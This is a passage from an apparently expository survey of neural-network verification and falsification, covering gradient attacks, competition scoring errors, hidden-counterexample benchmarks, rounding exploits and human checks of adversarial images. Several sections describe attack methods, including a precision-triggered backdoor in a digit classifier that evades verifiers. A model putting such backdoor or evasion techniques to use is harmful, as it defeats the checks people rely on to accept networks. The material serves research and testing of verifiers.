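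One approach estimates the slopes by changing each input slightly in turn. At (0.6, 0.4) in the example network, raising x1 by 0.01 leaves y at 0.7, while raising x2 by 0.01 increases it to 0.72. The estimated slopes are 0 and 2, which match the true gradient. This takes three runs of the network, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels would need 3,073 runs for every step. Other methods try random changes and keep those that lower the margin.

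Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, generates inputs at random and checks the outputs against the property. Shriver and colleagues note that fuzzing can check properties besides robustness, but someone has to write rules for each type of property that say how to change inputs and judge outputs.

SobolBox, a black-box tool by Sarthak Das, entered the competition in 2025 and 2026. It first tries points from a Sobol sequence, which cover a region more evenly than random draws do. It then uses a standard optimisation program to improve the points with the most extreme outputs. The 2026 version adds a particle swarm, in which many candidate points move through the region, guided by the best positions found so far.

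### When the gradient gives no direction

PGD can fail completely on a network that is easy to break. Consider another small network on the same square, again with the property y ≥ 0:

y = 0.1 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.8).

The property fails near the corner (1, 1), where the output is −0.1. But the unit is off in 98% of the square, where both slopes are zero, so PGD started at (0.6, 0.4) stays there even after a thousand steps. It reaches a violation only from the 2% of starting points close to the corner. A verifier would show immediately that the property fails, because x1 + x2 is at most 2 and the output at (1, 1) follows directly.

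*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples from one machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unstable, which weakened the attacks that researchers had used to test them. The paper's own attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

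When an operation had no useful gradient, one of their techniques was to compute the gradient using a smoother replacement, while still running the real network to get the output. In the small network above, this could mean treating the unit as always on when computing the gradient. Both slopes are then −1 everywhere, and PGD moves from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.6), (1, 0.8) and (1, 1), where the real network fails. For defences that add randomness, the team averaged the gradient over many runs.

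Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs, such as a black-box attack beating one that uses gradients, random sampling finding failures that PGD misses, or an attack still failing when it can change the input without limit.

One response was AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) put together. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth is a black-box search that doesn't use gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and for all but one, robust accuracy (the share of test inputs that withstood the attack) was lower than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

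A fixed suite of attacks can't be tailored to every defence, however. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one, although the defences' creators had already tried to design such attacks themselves. Accuracy measured under an attack is therefore only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower that bound.

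### What a clean search supports

If a network fails on a share p of inputs, n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n tests with no failures, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time. For small n the exact limit is slightly lower. Passing ten tests would rule out only failure rates above 26% for the example network. Passing 1.5 million tests, the number of encounters simulated in the early certification work on ACAS Xu, would put the rate below two in a million.

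The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. The example network fails on 5.1% of points spread evenly over the square, but it would fail on 51% of inputs if x2 always lay between 0 and 0.1 in use. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so a low failure rate offers little protection against one.

PGD doesn't estimate the failure rate, because the inputs it tests aren't a random sample. If 1,000 random restarts all fail to find a counterexample, the same calculation shows that this version of PGD would succeed from fewer than about 0.3% of starting points. There could still be counterexamples that it can't reach from any starting point.

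In practice, a thorough gradient search can still be informative. No tool in the 2026 competition found a counterexample to any of the vision-transformer properties that had survived the 1,000 restarts, and α,β-CROWN proved more than half of them. In comparisons on small networks, where a verifier can compute the smallest change that alters the label, good attacks also found changes fairly close in size to that minimum. But none of these networks had been designed to defeat the search.

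### Estimating rare failures

Measuring a failure rate of one in a billion by simple sampling would take several billion tests. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) instead uses multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones.

In the example network with b = −0.1, half of the points in the square give an output below 0.73. Half of those give an output below 0.35, half of those below 0.14, and half of those below 0.02. About 82% of that last group give an output below zero. The failure rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.82, or 5.1%, and each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. At each level, the program discards the points whose outputs are above the threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping their outputs below the threshold. Forty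 halvings would reach a probability of about one in a trillion.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turned this approach into a statistical test, which accepts a network as locally robust if its estimated failure probability is below a chosen level. They also derived guarantees for finite samples and applied the test to large image classifiers. Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated the probabilities of very rare outputs from small language models. Both methods they tested did better than ordinary sampling, and the better of the two was sampling that favoured inputs likely to produce the rare output.

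These estimates still depend on the chosen distribution of inputs. Splitting works best when the output falls gradually towards a failure. In the network whose unit is off in 98% of the square, the output is exactly 0.1 throughout that area, so intermediate thresholds can't guide the samples to the corner.

### SobolBox's "safe" answers

When SobolBox finds no counterexample, it can return either "safe" or "unknown". It returns "safe" if no output between the lowest and highest that its search found would violate the property. Unlike the range from bound propagation, this range can be narrower than the true one, because the search may have missed the most extreme outputs. Its developer describes the answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

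In the main track of the 2025 competition, the organisers accepted 1,122 of SobolBox's "safe" answers and 317 of its counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues counted another 55 results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with seven for all the other tools combined. Thirty-three of the 55 came from the networks built from 3-SAT problems, 21 from the sentence classifiers and one from the aircraft networks.

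The 3-SAT networks are a particularly bad case for sampling. They violate their property only at inputs where every number is exactly 0 or 1, so the failing inputs are isolated corners of the region and have no volume. A point drawn at random from the whole region has zero probability of landing on one, so even a correct estimate of the failure rate would be zero for a network that has counterexamples.

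The figure of 55 probably understates the problem. SobolBox received credit for 795 "safe" answers on the 1,080 sentence properties, but α,β-CROWN proved only 433 of the properties safe and found counterexamples to the other 647. When the organisers rescored the results with a rounding tolerance of one millionth for counterexamples, SobolBox lost credit for 382 of its "safe" answers, and its total of wrong or unsupported results rose to 437.

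Its "safe" answers were more reliable on the aircraft networks, which have far fewer inputs than the sentence classifiers. The organisers accepted 118 "safe" answers there under both scoring rules.

The 2026 version of SobolBox has a mode for inputs that must be 0 or 1, which rounds the sample points and never returns "safe". It found counterexamples for 49 of the 50 3-SAT networks that had one, and incurred no penalties there. SobolBox also returned no "safe" results on the sentence benchmark that year, and its penalties across the main track fell to two.

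### How far a simple attack gets

SuperSimple, the 2026 entry that runs PGD and then computes CROWN bounds without splitting, allows a rough comparison of the two tasks. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it partly to find out how many instances such basic methods could settle. The results that Ladner and colleagues report for SuperSimple and the winner, α,β-CROWN, add up as follows:

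| Benchmarks counted | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 1,007 | 1,182 | 544 | 1,982 |
| The 16 where SuperSimple settled anything | 1,007 | 1,087 | 544 | 1,607 |
| Those 16 without the sentence classifiers | 345 | 425 | 383 | 1,189 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. It settled nothing on eight benchmarks, perhaps because it couldn't process those networks in time. Leaving these out raises the figures to 93% and 34%. Almost two thirds of its counterexamples came from the sentence classifiers, but without them the gap is still large, at 81% and 32%.

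On the CIFAR-100 networks, which sort small photographs into 100 categories, SuperSimple matched all 33 of the winner's counterexamples but none of its 127 proofs. Across the 16 benchmarks, it found 80 fewer counterexamples than the winner. Of these 80, 45 came from a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from PGD, and 16 came from the 3-SAT networks.

These results suggest that when an ordinary network violates a property, a simple attack will usually find a violation, while proving that a property holds often requires branch and bound.

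The comparison probably overstates how well the attack works, though, because it counts only counterexamples that some tool found, and the easy ones are the most likely to be found. α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsettled, and some of those may have counterexamples that every search missed. SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a graphics processor, which may have reduced the number of both proofs and counterexamples it found.

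Running times vary by tool. On the first aircraft instances in the 2026 results, α,β-CROWN found each counterexample in less than half a second and typically took about two seconds to complete a proof. On the same instances, PyRAT mostly took longer to find counterexamples than to complete proofs.

### Why verifiers attack first

No sound verifier can prove a false property, so time spent computing bounds for one is wasted. Running a short attack first can avoid that waste by finding a counterexample, and it adds little to the running time if the property is true. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first tests a fixed number of samples. It computes bounds only if they all pass, starting with a loose method and moving on to more exact ones. Another 2026 entry, Agate, runs an attack and a proof method in parallel.

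A failed attack can also help with the proof. The lowest output it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum, while bound propagation gives a lower bound. In the example network with b = 0.5, PGD from (0.6, 0.4) ends at (0.6, 0), where y = 0.5. CROWN's lower bound for the square is 0, so the true minimum lies between 0 and 0.5. Branch and bound then raises the lower bound to 0.5, which equals the upper bound, so further splitting could not improve it.

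Anderson and colleagues built this exchange into a tool called Charon. It starts with a gradient search and stops if it finds a counterexample. Otherwise, it uses the lowest-margin input it found and other information about the problem to choose which geometric shapes to propagate through the network. If the proof attempt also fails, Charon divides the region in two and repeats the process on each part. Smaller regions give the proof method tighter bounds and make the gradient search more likely to find the lowest margin.

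Charon learns its rules for choosing shapes and dividing regions from a set of training problems. In the Charon paper's experiments, it solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal, an earlier verifier based on intervals, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Those figures measure the whole design, including the learned rules, so they don't isolate how much the attack contributed.

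## Can a reported proof or counterexample be wrong?

Both can be wrong, but a wrong counterexample is easy to catch by running the network on it. A reported proof of safety can't be checked this way, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes verifiers as complex programs, optimised for speed, that are usually too hard to verify themselves.

In the verification competition, a valid counterexample overrules every "safe" answer on the same instance. If no tool supplies one, all the "safe" answers earn points, including any false ones. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a case from 2023 in which the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool could find a counterexample, and the proofs were found to be unsound only later, because of problems with an external solver. ACT's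 2026 proofs of all the vision-transformer properties have the same weak support.

### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2^24 (16,777,216) is 2^24 + 2, so adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again. A computer working from left to right therefore gets 0 for 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 but 1 for 2^24 − 2^24 + 1. In the 64-bit format, it gets 1 for both.

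Rounding can also break properties that hold in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. Its exact output never falls as its input rises, but the output computed in 32-bit floating point sometimes does.

These differences are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is very close to the limit a property sets. In the 2025 competition, the organisers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so a real violation found on one machine could disappear when they replayed the counterexample on another.

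### How the competition checks counterexamples

One response is to allow a small tolerance, so that a counterexample counts if it almost meets the conditions. But a tolerance on the region or on the outputs changes the property being checked. In the two-unit example network with b = 0.000001, the lowest output in the square is 0.000001, so the property y ≥ 0 holds and a verifier can prove it. If inputs may lie outside the square by one millionth, the point (0.5, −0.000001) is allowed, and y = −0.000001 there. One tool can then prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both answers could count as correct.

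When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the 2025 results with a tolerance of one millionth, SobolBox lost credit for "safe" answers, and another 51 "safe" answers from other tools went from credited to wrong: 19 from NNV, 18 from CORA, 12 from NeuralSAT and 2 from PyRAT. Each tool's number of credited counterexamples stayed the same, so the exact scoring had apparently credited both "safe" answers and counterexamples on some of the same instances.

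Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input must satisfy the property's input limits exactly. The organisers ignore any output that the tool reports and run the network themselves, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on an ordinary processor. The result depends on the output:

- If it breaks the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and refutes any "safe" answer.
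- If it breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points but cannot refute another tool's proof.

Under these rules, the input (0.5, −0.000001) fails because it lies outside the square. A tool could instead submit (0.5, 0), where y = 0.000001, and earn points for a near miss. Another tool's proof would still be accepted, and that tool would no longer lose 150 points, so opposite answers can both earn points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is also a rounded calculation. Always using the same software makes the verdict on a borderline case repeatable, but a different program could still give a different verdict.

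### Wrong answers in 2026

Eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers or failed to back up a reported violation in the main track:

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Sentence classifiers (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classifiers (86) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classifiers (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT networks (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Digit classifier with distorted images (7) |
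| SobolBox | 2 | Image-generating networks (2) |
| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT networks (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Hidden counterexamples (1) |

Agate accounts for 84% of the total. Its developer, David Shriver, says a last-minute bug in the code that processed counterexamples before submission made them invalid. The figures fit that explanation. Agate incurred 661 penalties on the sentence classifiers, where other tools found 662 violated properties, and 46 on the aircraft networks, where they found 47. It probably detected most of these violations but recorded the wrong inputs. The bug left it with no credited counterexamples and a final score of zero.

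Each error carries a 150-point penalty, so a few can outweigh many correct answers. α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 instances in the hidden-counterexample benchmark correctly, but its one error put it behind Vibecheck, which settled 53 without a mistake. NeuralSAT's errors reduced its scores on two benchmarks to zero and kept it out of third place overall.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

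A false "safe" answer goes unnoticed if nobody can find the counterexample, so a good test needs counterexamples that its designers know but the tools can't easily find. The 3-SAT networks have known answers by construction. Zhou and colleagues instead trained networks to fail at points they chose.

They began with random inputs and labels. For half the inputs, they chose a second point near a corner of the surrounding region, with every value at least 98% of ε away from the original, and assigned it a wrong label. They then trained the network towards two conflicting goals. It had to give the chosen point its wrong label by only a small margin, because a large one made the point easier for attacks to find. It also had to classify everything else in the region correctly, so they repeatedly ran PGD and trained on the failures it found.

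Fixing the latest failures tended to bring back earlier ones, so the team trained on the results of up to 300 recent rounds of PGD at once. Across four settings of one network design, training on only the latest round left none of the ten possible hidden counterexamples, while training on 300 rounds left an average of about six to ten.

Finally, they attacked each finished network with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and kept only the counterexamples that both missed. This left 206 instances with hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. They added 260 ordinary instances so that developers couldn't assume every property was false. In two networks, they measured how far the hidden counterexamples lay from an input that the network classified correctly. The distance was on average less than 0.001, although the regions had radii of 0.2 and 0.5.

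The benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with an average-pooling layer, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly reported proofs of all nine properties that had hidden counterexamples. Average pooling slides a small window across an image and replaces the values inside it with their average. Both verifiers used the auto_LiRPA library, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. When it didn't, the library returned wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases.

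Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. In this case, even the tool's own developers had missed the problem. Huan Zhang, who co-leads the α,β-CROWN team, is one of the benchmark's creators.

Marabou 2023 reported proofs that wrongly ruled out all ten counterexamples hidden in a network that used the tanh function, and 19 of the 20 hidden in two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, though neither could process the transformers.

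Passing this test doesn't show that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that made them discard a random share of the new branches at each step of branch and bound. On four networks, the benchmark revealed no false proofs until the verifiers discarded at least 38% of those branches.

### Verified networks that fail in use

Even if a verifier has no such bugs, its proof may not apply to the program that people run, because that program doesn't compute exactly the function that the verifier analysed.

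Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs that break a robustness claim because of rounding. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes a mixed-integer program to Gurobi. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just calls the network robust around it, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth or less would change the answer.
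2. Use the verifier to find the input in the region where the correct label has almost the smallest lead.
3. Add random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that input, keeping those that reduce the lead, until rounding tips the network to another label.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts, which covered 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 small photographs, each tested with five ways of running the same network in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. It succeeded in half of the attempts on a fast calculation method with larger rounding errors, and in one eighth of those on the most resistant method.

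Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image to bring it close to the point of failure, so 82 in 320 is not an estimate of how often verified networks fail on ordinary images. The result matters if an attacker can choose the input. CROWN, which has looser bounds, was harder to exploit. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the darkened ones. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights, they got false robustness claims from CROWN too.

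Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, say a radius of 0.1 to support a claim about 0.09999, does not guarantee the claim unless someone has bounded the rounding error. A network's designer can magnify a tiny error by multiplying the outputs by a large number.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this weakness into a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular condition switches on. They added units to a digit classifier that detect how the computer does arithmetic. One detector computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is 2^24 for 32-bit arithmetic. The result is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit, and it controls whether the network answers normally. The classifier scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

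Other detectors respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers, which depends on the hardware, the software and how many images it processes at once. One backdoored network scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when PyTorch processed one image at a time, and 98.11% when it processed ten at once.

The hardest detector to catch adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. From left to right, the answer is 512. If the computer starts with ω instead, every added 1 is lost to rounding and the answer is 0. A verifier that follows the first order gets an interval containing only 512, even if it rounds its bounds outward at every step to stay safe, so it misses the backdoor. If it follows the second order with the same rounding, it gets an interval from 0 to 1,024, which covers both answers, and it detects the backdoor.

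Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All missed this backdoor and the one that detects precision. Four caught an easier version of the order detector, which the team attributed to luck. The hardest backdoor never activated in the eight computing environments they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still report it, because listing every order a real system might use is very difficult.

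An attacker has to supply the network to plant these backdoors, so they matter most to someone who relies on verification to accept a model from an untrusted source. Verifying in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the deployed program would still round. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound method will have to assume a fixed environment and follow its precision, rounding and order of operations. Jia and Rinard instead suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, coarse enough for the program to round away any numerical error. The verifier's results would then match the network's exactly, but there is much less research on training such networks.

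A falsifier can avoid this problem more simply by running the deployed program during its search. Any failure it finds is then a failure of that program, at least in the environment where the search took place.

### Proofs that another program can check

A more general remedy for bugs in the verifier is to have it write out its proof as a certificate. A much simpler program, the proof checker, can then confirm each step, so people need to trust only the checker.

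*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form of proof, a tree that copies the splits the verifier made. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers. The checker multiplies the branch's linear constraints by these numbers and adds them up, and the result must be an obvious contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

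For the example network with b = 0.5, the certificate has two branches, and each must contradict the assumption that y < 0:

- Where x1 ≥ x2, take y = h1 − h2 + 0.5, add h1 = x1 + x2 and subtract h2 = x1 − x2. This gives y = 2·x2 + 0.5. Adding 2 times the constraint x2 ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0.5.
- Where x1 < x2, h2 = 0 and the same steps give y = x1 + x2 + 0.5. Adding x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 once each gives y ≥ 0.5.

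The checker has to confirm the arithmetic and that the two branches cover every case. It doesn't need information about how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that writes certificates in Alethe, a standard format for logical proofs. An independent program, Carcara, checks them using arithmetic with as many digits as needed. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed. PICID gave one unsound answer in the tests, and the certificate for that answer showed which steps might have caused the error.

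Certificates can be very large, though. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units. PICID also handles only ReLU networks. Its certificates don't cover the first stage, in which it simplifies the network and the property, so a bug there could lead to a valid proof about the wrong problem.

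The checker can also contain bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural-network proofs that has itself been formally proved correct. Isac and colleagues say that it is still the only one they know of, and that it does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use, which restricts it to small networks. Carcara has no such proof, but it is much smaller than PICID. The competition's organisers call mandatory certificates for "safe" answers a longer-term goal.

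Checking a certificate would not expose the backdoor with 512 ones, because in exact arithmetic the detector always returns 512 and the network behaves normally. A checker could therefore correctly accept a proof that the network is safe.

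## What do human testers learn from an adversarial example?

Verifiers and falsifiers can find an input that violates a given property, but they can't determine whether the property makes sense for that input. The human tester Huang and colleagues proposed can judge three things these tools can't: whether the original label still fits the altered input, whether such an input could occur in use, and how much harm the error would do.

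If the original label still fits the adversarial example and the input could occur, the network has a fault and its developers should repair it. If the label no longer fits, the network's new answer may be correct, and whoever defined the region made it too wide. If the label fits but the input is very unlikely to occur, the repair can wait, unless an attacker could supply the input.

In the two-unit example network with b = −0.1, every failing input has x2 below 0.1. A tester who knows that the sensor supplying x2 never reads below 0.1 could give all these counterexamples low priority. A verifier couldn't infer this, because neither the network nor the property describes the sensor.

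### Altered images that no longer fit their labels

Researchers who attack classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, usually let each colour value change by up to 8/255 and count every wrong label as an error. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked how many of these errors people would also make. They trained a network that classified 73.71% of 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The people gave the original label to 64% of these images on average, and GPT-4 to 44%.

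The team counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. Even by this generous rule, 727 images (28%) were invalid. Some of these showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class.

Leaving out the invalid images raises the same network's score to 79.49%. With those images included, a network could reach 100% only by giving some of them labels that people consider wrong. The 28% is a rough estimate because there were only three human raters, all from the team that built the network.

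Once a network has learned to ignore faint noise, an attack has to alter features that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more easily. Checking labels therefore becomes more important as networks improve.

Invalid inputs can be even more common when a tool isn't confined to a small region. Test generators, which come from software engineering, create new images and keep those the network seems to misclassify. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) ran five of them and paid 220 crowd workers to say which class, if any, each image showed, with two workers judging each image. The workers recognised a digit in 96% of the generated handwritten digits and 81% of the generated house numbers. But on average only 38% of the recognisable house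 numbers still showed the digit the generator had started from.

The generator Sinvad, which alters the compact code from which a generative model produces an image, had the largest gap. Both workers recognised a digit in 67 of its 100 house-number images, but only 9% of those kept the original label. A developer who treated all 100 images as faults in the network would have had the workers' confirmation for about six.

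A generator's success rate can therefore be misleading. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) compares three generators of photographs, with 20 people judging the results. One generator, Mimicry, changed the classifier's answer in 82% to 95% of attempts, but people thought that only 29% of its images still showed the original object. They thought the same of 46% and 79% of the images from the other two generators.

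Testers who check whether generated images are valid should also sample from the apparent failures, not from everything the generator produced. In *DILLEMA* (2025), people gave the expected label to 299 of 300 randomly sampled images, but they judged only 82.7% of the images that the network misclassified to be valid. Invalid images are rare overall, but a good network is especially likely to give them an unexpected label. For example, if three images in 1,000 were invalid, and the network "misclassified" those three and 14 valid ones, 18% of the apparent failures would be invalid.

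### Networks that ignore real changes

A region that is too wide causes another problem. If some inputs in the region deserve a different label, local robustness requires the network to give them the wrong one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such an input an invariance adversarial example, because its true label changes but the network's answer stays the same. It satisfies the robustness property, so a falsifier, which looks for violations, will not report it.

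The team studied handwritten digits, for which researchers had trained and certified networks at unusually large radii. At a radius of 0.4, a black background pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white stroke can fall from 1 to 0.6. This shrinks the contrast between them from 1 to 0.2, which leaves a lot of room for turning one digit into another. To do this automatically, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original within the radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

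Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label:

| Radius | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues tested these digits on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 digits that the program had altered at that radius, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even when the change had led people to choose a different one.

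Training for robustness made networks agree with people less often. When changes of at most 0.3 led people to give digits new labels, an ordinary network agreed with those labels 33% of the time, while a network trained on PGD examples at that radius never did. Across a series of networks, agreement fell as the training radius grew, and even radii below 0.1 lowered it somewhat.

Ordinary test scores don't reveal the problem because standard digit images are clean, centred and upright, so a network can do well on them with crude cues that are hard to disturb. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in this dataset, though not in handwriting in general. Shifting and rotating the training images helped, but networks trained to be robust within large radii still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

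A smaller radius avoids some of these errors, but no single radius suits every image, because some digits need a much larger change than others to become a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure that always matches human categories is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a measure you could label any new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Testers can still correct the region for individual images. If they agree that an altered image at distance d has a new label, the radius around the original should be smaller than d.

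### How viewing time and instructions affect the verdict

A tester's answer depends partly on how long they look at the image. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 38 people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some images by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps to make ten networks mistake one class for the other.

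Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. Any noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so the team also tested the same noise flipped upside down, which reduced accuracy less for 22 of the 35. In another test, where neither option was correct, people favoured the class that the attack had targeted.

People with unlimited time generally still saw the original class, although Elsayed and colleagues based this claim mostly on their own inspection of the images. A tester who rushes could therefore report that the correct label has changed when the original still fits, and developers might then shrink the region or dismiss a real fault.

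The wording of the question also matters. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran eight experiments in which they asked a total of 1,800 people to guess how a network had labelled an image. In the first, participants looked at 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Choosing between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's 74% of the time.

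In a later experiment, people saw 100 handwritten digits that an attack had altered. The attack's creators had reported that people still read such digits correctly. Zhou and Firestone instead asked participants which other digit the network had classified each one as, and 89% of participants guessed better than chance. So a tester may understand why a network classified a 4 as a 7 and still be sure that it is a 4. Testers can check the label by naming the digit, and can help explain the error by guessing the network's answer. The guesses were far from perfect, though, and with so many possible answers, a participant could beat chance and still be wrong most of the time.

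The instructions and answer options given to testers can also determine the result. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) reports that three people labelled each of 5,400 attacked images and chose the original subject more than 99% of the time. Their only options were the original subject, the class the attack aimed for and two unrelated classes, so they could not say that an image was unclear or looked fake. The five annotators in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) worked from written rules for deciding whether two pictures showed the "same item". These rules allowed added or missing accessories but not a badly distorted shape. A stricter rule about accessories would have made some of the same images invalid.

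People disagree even with identical instructions, so a single tester's verdict on an image can be weak evidence. The pairs of workers in Riccio and Tonella's study agreed on whether a house-number image was valid in only 68% to 76% of cases, depending on the generator. The study left out the disputed images, which were probably the hardest to judge. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, agreement between raters was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

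### Keeping the search close to realistic inputs

When a property covers every possible image, a falsifier often returns something that looks like television static. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, tried to avoid this by putting a generative model in front of the network. Their main choice was a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress training images into short codes and redraw them. The part that redraws them is called the decoder. If D is the decoder and f the network, the tool checks this property instead:

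for every code z whose entries all lie between −c and c, f(D(z)) is acceptable.

The tool now searches over codes, so every counterexample is an image that the decoder can produce. The team tested this approach with four gradient attacks and three verifiers, on a small clothing classifier and on DroNet, the drone-steering network. They trained 93 generative models, 91 of them for clothing. One clothing property required "sandal" to score higher than "shirt" whenever the network's top label was "sneaker".

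To measure realism, Toledo and colleagues checked how closely a larger autoencoder could reproduce each counterexample, on a scale where 1 means an exact copy. Adding the generative model raised the median for the clothing classifier from below 0.1 to above 0.6, but PGD then found counterexamples in 71 of 100 runs, down from 85. On DroNet, PGD without a generative model found counterexamples to all ten properties in each of five runs. With an autoencoder it found 28 counterexamples, covering six properties, and with another type of generative model it found only nine, covering two.

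The missing counterexamples could be irrelevant static or realistic images that the generative model can't produce. The proofs are also limited by what the model can produce. The verifier nnenum completed 25 proofs with the autoencoder, whereas no verifier had proved any of the properties without it. But that autoencoder's codes contained just two numbers, so the proofs cover only the images you can get by varying those two numbers. A new photograph of a shoe will almost certainly not be exactly one of them.

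The measure of realism also favours the kind of image that autoencoders produce. The team inspected the counterexamples and found them much more realistic, but left a study with other people for later. Some models with longer codes produced oddities, such as a sandal that seemed to be printed on a shirt, so someone would still need to check the results.

A generative model can at least reduce the number of useless images people have to inspect. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports that the share of test cases that two assessors accepted rose from 44% to 80% when a generator of handwritten digits was restricted to more typical latent codes. The 44% came from only 25 cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

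### Can a program do the tester's job?

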